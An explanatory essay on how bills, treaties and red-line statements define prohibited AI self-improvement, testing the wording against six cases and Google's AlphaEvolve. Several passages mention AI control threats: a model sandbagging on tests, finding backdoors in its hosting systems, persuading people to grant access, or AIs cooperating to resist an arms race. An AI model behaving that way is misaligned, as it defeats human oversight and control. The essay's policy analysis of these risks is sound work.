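# How proposals to restrict AI define prohibited AI research and self-improvement

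## What the proposals try to forbid, and the parts of a prohibition

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. It includes everything from ideas and experiments to training code, data and chips. In automated AI research, AI systems do this work with little or no human direction. An AI engages in self-improvement when it works on itself or on the model that will replace it. If each improved system then does the next round, the process is recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a think-tank project, describes a "compounding feedback loop" in which a system improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects small gains to accumulate across models,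 tools and the software that connects them, rather than a single breakthrough. Gradual gains would make legislation harder to draft, because a prohibition needs a point at which it starts to apply.

People who want the loop forbidden worry that it would move too fast and that people would lose control of it. Some economic models predict that automation would compress many years of AI progress at the current rate into months, according to the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, leaving governments and safety testers much less time to react. Mistakes could also pass from one generation of models to the next. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, warns in his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that once machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast".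 The eventual fear is artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody might be able to control. These worries have spread beyond campaigners. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. By December, the British politician Andy Burnham was warning that recursive self-improvement could take humans out of the loop, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

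### How much AI research AI already does

"AI improving AI" also fairly describes an ordinary working day at an AI company. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports as the main result that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The team tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

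The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

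One job shows what lies behind the averages. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. Moving Claude onto an unfamiliar make of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. This year the company gave the task to its Mythos model, which had Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". Claude ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. (At OpenAI, by Willison's account, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents went from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.)

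The chip port was AI R&D, done by an AI with hardly any human supervision, and it benefited the model's own product line. Few people would see it as the start of a runaway process, but anyone drafting a ban on "AI improving AI" has to decide whether the ban covers it.

### The texts and their legal status

Nothing in the table below is law. The documents range from open letters to numbered bills, and a phrase that works well in an open letter may be useless in a criminal court.

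Statements commit their signatories to a position but leave the definitions to others. Scientists from China and the West issued one in Beijing in March 2024, under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, issued its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the institute's policy director, calls for immediate limits on the use of self-improvement in particular.

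Model texts go further and offer governments something to adopt. The campaign group ControlAI published one in 2024, a plan called *A Narrow Path*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, produced another in 2025, a draft treaty.

ControlAI also wrote the British bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning one from an individual member rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government does not support this one, though ministers are "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

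In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, Casar told a podcast that the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

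Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has announced a similar bill but has released only a summary, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. No news coverage up to early December reports that he has introduced it. Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan have introduced their bill, which bans nothing but would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems do AI research. It is relevant here because a government must be able to measure self-improvement to enforce a ban on it.

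| Text | Author | Date | Legal status, early December 2026 | Operative idea or words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Beijing statement | Chinese and Western scientists | March 2024 | Statement | No self-improvement without human approval |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Statement | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
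| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | 2024 | Model text (policy plan) | No AIs improving AIs |
| Draft international agreement | MIRI | 2025 | Model text (treaty) | Limits on the research itself, whoever does it |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | September 2026 | Announced; summary only | No models that recursively self-improve, until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
| "Skinny bill" on RSI | Casar | November 2026 | Idea announced; no text | "Ban RSI" |
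| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI; introduced by Sobel | September 2026 | Introduced, UK Parliament | "automated AI research and development" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | Introduced, US Congress | "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides and Harrigan | 2026 | Introduced, US Congress | Monitoring only |

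Even for introduced bills, the definitions have changed. The sponsors' first summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself, three weeks later, required the system to beat human performance in most of those tasks. This part of the definition therefore no longer covers a system that only matches human performance.

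### Capability, activity and outcome

A capability rule forbids building or having a thing that is able to do something. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to own a flick knife, whose blade springs out at the press of a button, even if the knife never leaves a kitchen drawer. An activity rule forbids conduct, regardless of the result. A driver who holds a phone to make a call breaks the law even on an empty road. An outcome rule forbids a result, whatever causes it. If a city caps the noise at a neighbour's window, the cap applies whether the noise comes from a drill or a barking dog.

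Each kind of rule has a weakness when applied to AI. A capability rule can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, but research ability, meaning how well a system can do AI R&D, is hard to measure, and enforcement depends on a test that a court will accept. An activity rule avoids the test, but inspectors have to know what goes on inside the laboratory, and a company that reaches the same capability by an unlisted route has broken no rule. An outcome rule covers every route but takes effect late, when it might no longer be possible to stop a superintelligent system.

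Bans on capabilities and bans on outcomes overlap somewhat. Drafters have to describe superintelligence by what it can do, so a ban on it looks like a capability rule. But such a ban rules out an end point that developers could reach in many ways, whereas a ban on research ability blocks one of those ways. The distinction is useful because a company can have a very good automated researcher and still be a long way from superintelligence.

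Real bills mix these types. The Sanders-Casar bill bans an outcome, superintelligence, and also bans any system that shows one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI R&D. It also pauses work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines, according to Stan, as systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations. A critic in Reason argues that the capability clause makes the rest redundant, since the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right, the bill outlaws existing products, and the separate definition of superintelligence adds little.

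A rule's wording can fail its purpose in two ways. It can leave a loophole, meaning conduct that the rule should stop but doesn't forbid, or it can be overbroad, meaning that it forbids harmless conduct. Changing the wording to fix one problem usually makes the other worse.

### The parts of a prohibition

Whichever type a drafter chooses, the rule has to specify details that slogans such as "Ban RSI" leave out: who acts, what is improved, by how much, with what human involvement and with what intent.

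The actor, meaning whoever the prohibition binds, is harder to specify than it seems. One cannot fine or imprison a model, so "no AI may improve itself" has to become a duty on some person or company. The Sanders-Casar bill places that duty on anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a forbidden system. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, suggested a narrower duty, under which only the laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to stop using it for frontier AI work. Everyone else would keep access, and the frontier would then stand still "by definition". Howard opposes slowing AI down and meant the suggestion as a challenge to Anthropic, but it shows that a prohibition could make the same act lawful for one company and unlawful for another.

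The next part of a prohibition is its object, the thing being improved. "Itself" might mean the running system, its stored weights, the next model in the series or any AI at all. The improvement might be to the model or to the things around it. Anthropic had to draw such a line for its own purposes in June, when it announced hidden safeguards that would make Claude less useful for outsiders' work on frontier models. Its examples of such work were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it backed down after an outcry from researchers. The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has a much broader list of AI R&D, which includes research hypotheses, training data, evaluation methods and the manufacture of specialised hardware.

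Most texts use adverbs to describe quantity. The American bill covers AI that "greatly" accelerates research, and the British draft covers AI that carries it out "to a substantial extent." METR's figures include two estimates for the same company in the same autumn, which put its research at 1.1 and 2.9 times its former pace. Only the higher estimate would surely count as "greatly" accelerated, so the word does little to settle whether the definition applies. A numerical threshold such as 10²⁵ operations is far easier to apply, but it measures the size of a training run, not who or what did the research.

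Human involvement can come before, during or after the work. The test in the British draft is whether a person gave approval "in advance of each material stage". The Whitesides-Harrigan bill would let federal evaluators ask how much work AI completed without human review, which concerns involvement after the work is done. Under Khanna's plan, approval must come from a federal agency, so a laboratory's own engineers could not supply it however closely they watched. Some texts make self-improvement lawful once a person has authorised it or taken part in it, which may be called a human-approval condition. The strength of this condition depends on what the person must know and do, because an engineer can approve a plan after reading it for an hour or by just clicking "yes".

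Another part of a prohibition is the intent it requires. The British draft requires intent for the offence of pursuing automated AI research as such, but only recklessness for developing superintelligence. The American bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. Whether a researcher foresaw what a system would become matters a great deal, because the maximum penalty is life imprisonment in the British draft and 20 years in the American bill. A capability rule can omit intent altogether, which makes it harder to evade but easier to break by accident.

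### Six test cases

The following six cases put these parts under strain. All are close to things that AI companies do now or could soon do.

(A) An engineer writes training code with an AI assistant and reviews every change. In this baseline case, a person directs the work and understands the result, while the AI writes code quickly and makes good suggestions. Wording that forbids case A forbids much of present-day AI engineering, whatever its drafters intended.

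(B) An agent speeds up the low-level code that will train its successor. Anthropic's chip port is a similar case. The company can use the saved compute to train a larger model, but the agent doesn't decide what the successor will learn or how it will behave. Whether the agent has "improved" its successor depends on whether the rule counts efficiency as improvement.

(C) Agents choose, run and interpret experiments overnight, while a person approves the plan in the evening and the results in the morning. Between those approvals, the agents may switch lines of inquiry several times without anyone there to object. Case C is the hard one for any human-approval condition, because whether it meets the condition depends largely on whether the night counts as one stage of research or many.

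(D) One model generates and grades another's training data. The first model might write thousands of mathematical problems, mark the second model's attempts and keep the good ones as training examples for the second. Nobody has designed an experiment or changed any code, and if the models come from different families, "self-improvement" hardly fits either. But the second model's new skill comes from the first, and if the second later does the same for the first, the pair forms a loop even though neither model trains itself.

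(E) A model trained on mathematics and programming turns out much better at AI research, though nobody intended that. This would not be very surprising, since much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming. No AI made the improvement, so a rule against automated research does not apply. A capability rule applies as soon as someone runs a test that detects the improvement, which gives the company a reason not to run the test.

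(F) Agents automate safety research, and one finding also reduces the computing power needed for training. In the investor video, Brown explained that a discovery that cuts this need to a quarter lets a company train the same model with 25 units instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a model that would have required 400. A safety result with that side effect is also a capability result. If a ban exempts safety research, every laboratory has a motive to label its work as safety research. The British draft refuses such an exemption by ruling out the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", but a ban without one may apply to the people trying to make AI controllable.

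## Which AI may not improve which: A Narrow Path and the meaning of "self"

Before approval or intent matters, Cases B and D raise the question of which AI has to do the improving, and which AI has to get better, for a rule to apply. One answer is "No AI may improve itself". *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, gives a different answer without the word "self" in its condition "No AIs improving AIs".

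The plan has three phases. Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Phase 1 adds international bodies to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, and Phase 2 focuses on the science of powerful AI that people can control. The condition on AIs improving AIs is part of Phase 0, which also includes measures such as bans on AIs that can break out of their environment and on "unbounded" AIs, systems whose capabilities their developers cannot predict.

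In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti argued that whatever limits a government puts on AI, an AI that can improve itself or other AIs makes them easy to escape. If a law caps the computing power used for training, for example, the cap holds capability down only until someone finds a much more efficient way to train, and an automated researcher might find one every month. So the condition exists largely to protect the other rules. This also explains why ControlAI did not limit the condition to an AI that rewrites itself, since the cap fails just as badly if one company's model finds the more efficient method and a different model benefits.

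### Found systems

Because "AI" is loosely defined, a literal ban on AIs improving AIs might cover a handwritten program that tunes the settings of another. ControlAI narrowed the ban by coining the term "found system".

The definition starts from how software was made. People write an ordinary program line by line, but for a large language model, engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model scores well on its training task. Mathematical optimisation has "found" the weights, and no engineer could say what most of them are for. Miotti also calls such systems "grown".

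The policy then applies the term to both the AI that makes the improvement and the AI that is improved, which gives four combinations. Handwritten code may improve handwritten code, which Miotti gives as an example of what the policy leaves alone. By the same logic, handwritten code may improve a found system. The policy needs to allow this because a training procedure is handwritten code that improves a found system. A found system may improve handwritten code, as when a language model fixes a bug in an accounting program. Only the last combination, a found system improving a found system, is unlawful, and the policy does not restrict what people may improve.

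ControlAI drew the line there for two reasons. Developers understand found systems poorly and cannot predict what they will be able to do. And if such systems improve one another at "machine speed", in Miotti's phrase, people cannot follow what is happening. In an online discussion when the plan came out, ControlAI also claimed that the definition made the condition much less burdensome, since it now affected only a very small share of all AI activities and left most harmless software alone.

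A reader in the same discussion was not persuaded and asked whether the definition would cover almost everything that matters. Nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, run on weights that developers found by optimisation. They usually use gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors.

This is right about the category, since the definition mostly excludes software that few people would call AI. But a rule's burden depends on what it stops people doing, and here ControlAI has a decent answer. Miotti intends to cover systems like ChatGPT, yet under the condition anyone could still build one and use it to draft letters or check contracts. Only using it to improve another model would be unlawful. Most of the reduction in burden therefore comes from the word "improving", and rather little from "found".

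That answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Some of that code surely runs products and billing and has nothing to do with training, but the "very small share" of activities that the condition affects now includes much of the daily work at the companies the plan is about.

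### Too unpopular or too weak

An earlier critic in that discussion had argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or, if softened, too weak to be useful. The critic also doubted that it addressed many dangers the plan's other conditions missed, and preferred a less demanding version that kept those conditions and relied more on reacting to risks as they appeared. ControlAI replied by pointing to the found-systems definition. This answers the concern about unpopularity among people who write ordinary software, but does little to resolve the critic's dilemma, which is about AI companies.

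The dilemma came up in an interview with Miotti, when the host asked about an OpenAI researcher who generates code with a language model and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti called this example, which is close to case A, interesting but did not say whether it should be prohibited. The "clear case" for prohibition, Miotti said, is "having GPT-4 considerably help with the development of GPT-5". Miotti considered using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, or in chip design, clearly outside the policy. Cases in between fall on a spectrum, in Miotti's view, and the danger grows as more work is delegated to AI. Miotti said that companies should have protocols against recursive improvement and teach their staff not to attempt it, and that courts can settle the edge cases.

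Without the word "considerably", the condition would forbid case A, since a found system has written code that makes another found system better. Because the word is there, a court would have to decide how much of GPT-5 came from GPT-4. If a thousand engineers each accept a few dozen suggestions a day, no single suggestion helps considerably, but the total may be enormous. A company could deliberately split up the help so that no part of it is considerable, or never add it up. A drafter could close the gap by counting all the help that goes into one model, but then case A would again be unlawful at any company where enough engineers use an assistant.

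Outside critics also objected to the plan's definitions. In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs AI-safety hackathons, held a sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the summary of Gideon Daniel Giftson T.'s entry, which began by correcting vague definitions and judged the plan's policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. A reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which a system does worse on a test than it could. A hackathon entry is weak evidence, but Giftson also proposed a remedy, with oversight starting at chip manufacture and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. Such a moratorium would not require a theory of which AI improves which, but it would lose the narrow scope that the found-systems definition was meant to provide. Giftson conceded that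 even this would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

### Itself, its successor, or any AI

The idea of a runaway loop was originally about machines designing other machines, rather than a machine improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes, that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Salvaggio credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement", along with the picture of a "seed AI" that creates better versions of itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) returns to Good's broader idea, stating that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself. The loop can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

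A drafter who writes "itself" therefore picks the narrowest of three possible objects. AI companies mostly make progress by training a new model and retiring the old one. On a strict reading, the old model has not improved itself, so the ban does not cover the usual way AI gets better.

"Self" can also be read very broadly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of research papers on self-improvement, counts a paper as involving a "self" if the thing that changes includes the system running the improvement loop. That system includes its weights, its memory, the software harness around it and the component that proposes improvements. The rule is sensible for sorting papers, but in a statute it might cover any company whose assistant keeps notes on a customer's preferences and does better the next day.

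Extending the ban to successors brings it closer to industry practice. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a red line from scientists under which no AI may improve itself without explicit human approval. The red line's original wording also covers new systems that the AI creates. But a ban that covers successors needs a test for which models count as successors, and there is no reliable way to trace one model to another. GPT-5 follows GPT-4 by name, but if a company trains its next model from scratch, the two may share no weights, and the company can choose a new name. A model that improves a rival's product, or another product from the same company, is not improving its own successor.

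A Narrow Path applies its condition to any found system, so a system's name and descent don't matter. This also makes the condition too broad, in a way ControlAI probably did not intend. Companies have commonly made chatbots helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate some of the chatbot's answers, the company trains a second model to predict those ratings, and this reward model then scores many more answers than people could. The chatbot learns from the scores. Optimisation found both the reward model and the chatbot, so one found system has improved another, probably considerably. A small trained classifier that removes spam from a larger model's training data raises the same problem. Unless "improving" means something narrower than "making better", the condition forbids both practices.

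### Two models that teach each other

The word "itself" most clearly fails to describe Case D, in which two models take turns teaching each other, because neither model changes its own weights, sets its own problems or marks its own attempts.

Two models can form a loop of improvement even if neither directly improves itself. Suppose each unit of improvement in the first model produces 1.5 units in the second, and each unit in the second produces 0.8 in the first. A one-unit gain in the first model then leads to a further gain of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 units in that model after one circuit and 1.44 after the next, and the gains keep growing as long as those rates hold. If the product of the two rates were below 1, the gains would shrink toward zero. An inspector who checked each model separately for direct self-improvement would correctly find none, even while the pair improved by more with each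 circuit.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a short policy proposal on the forum LessWrong, would regulate the feedback loop directly. It borrows its terms from control theory. An open-loop system carries out a plan without being able to change it in light of the results, so a person has to step in to improve the system. A closed-loop system takes its results as input and can adjust. The proposal would restrict AI that can modify its own behaviour "without going through a training process with a human in the loop", especially AIs used to improve themselves or to train other AIs.

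The author acknowledges several problems with this approach. No system is truly open-loop, because every system gets feedback from the physical world. Anyone can make a closed loop by joining two open-loop systems, as in case D. The same system may also look open or closed depending on how it is viewed. For example, a language model that never changes its weights can still use its memory to change what it does. A closed-loop system might be mistaken for an open-loop one until it is too late to control. And people will keep improving open-loop systems, so those can become dangerous with a human in the loop. The author would still support a moratorium and guesses, without a calculation, that it might make the world 20% safer.

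One commenter raised the problem of overbreadth in the replies, pointing out that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks in them since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars, drones and even some ovens and heating systems work on similar principles. Engineers already limit how far and how fast such a controller may adjust, and the commenter thought that any rule about keeping humans in the loop should start from that practice. The suggestion is a good one for these controllers, but it helps less with case D, where the limit would have to apply to the combined effect of two models, which may belong to different companies.

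The obvious fix is to treat the pair as the "self", but the same could be done with a larger group. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a whole AI research and development system as the unit, including the models, the training and testing steps, and possibly the human researchers. In its mathematical model, whether the improvement loop runs away depends on how much of each improvement survives the development process and returns as research productivity, how much harder the next improvement has become, and how long each cycle takes, regardless of which AI improved which. The loop can be nearly complete even when many people take part, if they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently.

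Treating the whole laboratory as the "self" seems to describe the danger better than any definition that names a single model, but it cannot work as a prohibition on its own. Under that definition, an AI company's ordinary business is self-improvement, so a rule would need some further element, such as a limit on the speed of improvement, to separate the dangerous kind from routine product development.

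### Who marks the work

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, and doubts that a sealed loop would produce much improvement. The article compares such a loop to a microphone placed in front of its own speaker, which feeds the output back in until it breaks down into noise. Running many agents at once does not help much if they are all copies of one trained model, because improvement needs variety. Salvaggio adds that recent gains have come largely in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that much research can't be checked this way.

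The argument relies on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical field, which holds that every self-improvement loop depends on the claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". The loop can get no better than that signal. In case D, the signal is the first model's marking, so if the first model marks badly, the second learns to produce answers that get high marks whether or not they are good.

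Salvaggio also describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The human researchers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research itself. They did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

This is decent evidence against leaving agents alone with a research question. It is much weaker evidence against AI speeding up AI research, since METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast while people there still chose the questions and threw out the failures. If agents fail at research on their own but succeed when people are involved, a ban on an AI improving "itself" would prohibit only the approach that fails.

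The survey reports that researchers have begun to apply the same loops to the marker, which complicates drafting. Some agents revise their own marking criteria, and some projects mainly improve the checking model. Suppose a third model improves the marker in case D. The second model will learn more from the next round, although the third produced none of the second's training data. A ban on any found system improving any other still applies, because the marker is also a found system. But if the marker is a handwritten test and an AI rewrites it, the AI has improved only code, which remains lawful under the definition.

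### AlphaEvolve and case B

A well-documented real example of Case B is AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind (2025) announced, which uses the company's Gemini language models to write better algorithms. According to Google Cloud, the models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and an evolutionary procedure picks which versions to combine and alter further. The models then receive the scores and propose the next changes.

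AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in Gemini's own training by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel multiplies large matrices, an operation that takes up much of the work in training a model. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used method for another heavy calculation in language models, by up to 32.5%. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

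A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19% less time. If that saves only 1% of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for roughly a twentieth of the total. Whether the agent improved its successor "considerably" therefore depends on the measure. The improvement is perhaps considerable for the kernel, but hardly so for the training run. The change in engineers' time is larger than either, and may matter most for the pace of research. If a rule doesn't specify which measure applies, whoever does the measuring can choose.

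Careful readers also disagree about whether this was self-improvement. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that the agent had improved the systems that power it. The kernel result would probably not count under the test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, because a training kernel is not part of the weights, memory or harness of the system that ran the loop. Both descriptions are fair, because the result did not immediately improve the models inside AlphaEvolve but did make later Gemini models cheaper to train.

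The found-systems definition is also hard to apply to the kernel, a piece of code that engineers can read and that sits between two found systems, Gemini and the next Gemini. If the ban covers improving a model indirectly through code, it covers AlphaEvolve, provided the improvement meets the "considerably" threshold. Miotti's example of GPT-4 and GPT-5 suggests that the ban should cover such indirect improvement, since GPT-4 would help mainly by writing code. But the kernel might itself count as a found system, because a search guided by scores found it and no person wrote it. Then any agent that keeps revising a web page until the page passes its tests would be one found system improving another, and the exemption for ordinary software would shrink as AI wrote more of it.

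Google's other results with AlphaEvolve make the line look even stranger. The tool found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, according to Google Cloud. It also proposed a change to the design of Google's AI chips, which the chip designers checked and accepted, according to VentureBeat. All these gains give Google more computing power for training. The scheduler is ordinary software, and Miotti put chip design outside the policy, so the ban could cover only the kernels. A company that wanted more computing power for its next model could use the agent on scheduling and chip design instead.

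The table applies the three objects to both cases.

| What the AI may not improve | Case B: agent speeds up its successor's training code | Case D: two models generate and grade each other's training data | Harmless conduct at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Lawful | Lawful | Assistants that keep notes, if memory is part of "itself" |
| Its successors | Forbidden, if efficiency counts as improvement | Lawful if the models come from different families | Reviewed coding help on the next model (case A) |
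| Any found system | Forbidden, if efficiency counts and the ban looks through the code | Forbidden | Reward models, spam filters for training data, case A |

### Whether an AI would want to

None of the three objects specifies who starts the process. In stories about runaway AI, the machine usually starts it, on the reasoning that more ability makes almost any goal easier to reach. Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act, and the argument works with that reading.

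Salib applies the usual case for worrying about AI to AI systems themselves. A less capable AI, like people, has reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from its own. Suppose a system trained to make paper clips can build a stronger one. If it gives the new system a different goal, the two compete for steel. They also compete if it copies its own scoring formula and that formula credits each system only for the clips it makes itself. The first system could instead share a single formula with the new one, or retrain its own weights and so become the new system. Salib thinks that even this is unsafe, because training often produces goals that merely resemble the formula. The first system may have come to value bending metal into clip shapes, while the second, pushed towards efficiency, may come to value casting them. More clips would then be made, but the first system's goal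 of bending metal would be defeated.

Exact copies still pose the problem if each copy's goal refers to itself. Faster hardware is a safer route, though it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory. Salib's argument depends on whether the system's goals survive, which is equally uncertain for a modified self and a separate successor, so it does not need to settle whether a retrained system is still the "same" one. For drafters, this suggests that the danger does not obviously change when an AI improves a separate system instead of itself.

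Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities. Seeing the risk of self-improvement is the easiest, improving itself is harder, and making a stronger system share its goals is the hardest. An AI that gained them in that order would see the risk before it could improve itself, and would hold back until it had the third ability. Salib also argues that AIs could cooperate to resist an arms race better than people do, and predicts that once AI reaches roughly human level, progress will stall for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

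Salib's prediction that AIs would seldom choose to improve themselves is hard to test, because so far the choice has not been theirs. Anthropic's Mythos model moved Claude onto AMD's chips in three days because the company gave it the job, so the example doesn't show what a model would do unprompted. Salib's argument also assumes a system with settled goals of its own and the freedom to refuse work, and a commercial coding agent may have neither. The example does show that a company already assigns its models work on its own AI systems. If Salib is right, a rule against AIs that improve themselves on their own initiative would forbid something that seldom happens. If Salib is wrong, the rule would prevent more, but in either case it would not restrict a company that orders its agents to build the next model.

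"No AIs improving AIs" avoids this mistake because it applies regardless of whose idea the improvement was. It does not cover another possibility Salib raises, that people build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. Because the duty has to fall on people and companies, Miotti discusses protocols and staff training. ControlAI's later UK bill dropped the reference to AIs improving AIs and made it an offence for a person to pursue automated AI research.

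## Red-line statements that permit self-improvement with human approval

Several international statements draw a red line, meaning a limit that nobody should cross, at AI that improves itself without a person's permission. A company that orders its agents to build the next model has plainly approved their work, so these statements could allow it. Each statement covers the subject in a few sentences at most, so its meaning depends heavily on individual words.

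### Approval and assistance

The earliest version, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing. The scientists there included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The first of its five red lines is that AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an AI would need permission to train its own replacement.

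The words "be able to" make this a capability rule. The choice looks deliberate, because the next red line, on power seeking, is an activity rule that forbids systems to "take actions" that unduly increase their influence. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), also describes a ban on developing systems that can improve autonomously. An inspector would therefore have to check whether the system could still improve itself if everyone at the company withheld permission and help. A system that could do so would break the rule even if it had never tried.

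A company could pass that test with a model too weak to do the work. It could also build a strong model and block its access to what the work requires, such as the weights, the training code and the computing power. The wording allows either, but a strong model stays within the rule only as long as those restrictions hold. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed session in London. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants warned that a capable model might find backdoors in the systems that host it, or persuade people to get it what it cannot access itself.

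The scientists in Beijing said developers should be responsible for showing, by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. Proving that a system can't do something is hard. Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) acknowledged that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. It proposed early-warning thresholds to mark the levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. It gave no figures for these thresholds and called for more scientific consensus on the red lines themselves.

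The Beijing wording sets no minimum size for a self-improvement, so it covers a 1% gain as well as a doubling. It does set a minimum ability for new systems, relative to the system that creates them. Companies often use a large model to train a smaller and cheaper one, and the rule does not cover this as long as the small model is clearly weaker.

### Authorisation alone

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it. Self-improvement is mentioned only in the campaign's answers to frequently asked questions, not in the call itself. One example of a possible red line given there would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

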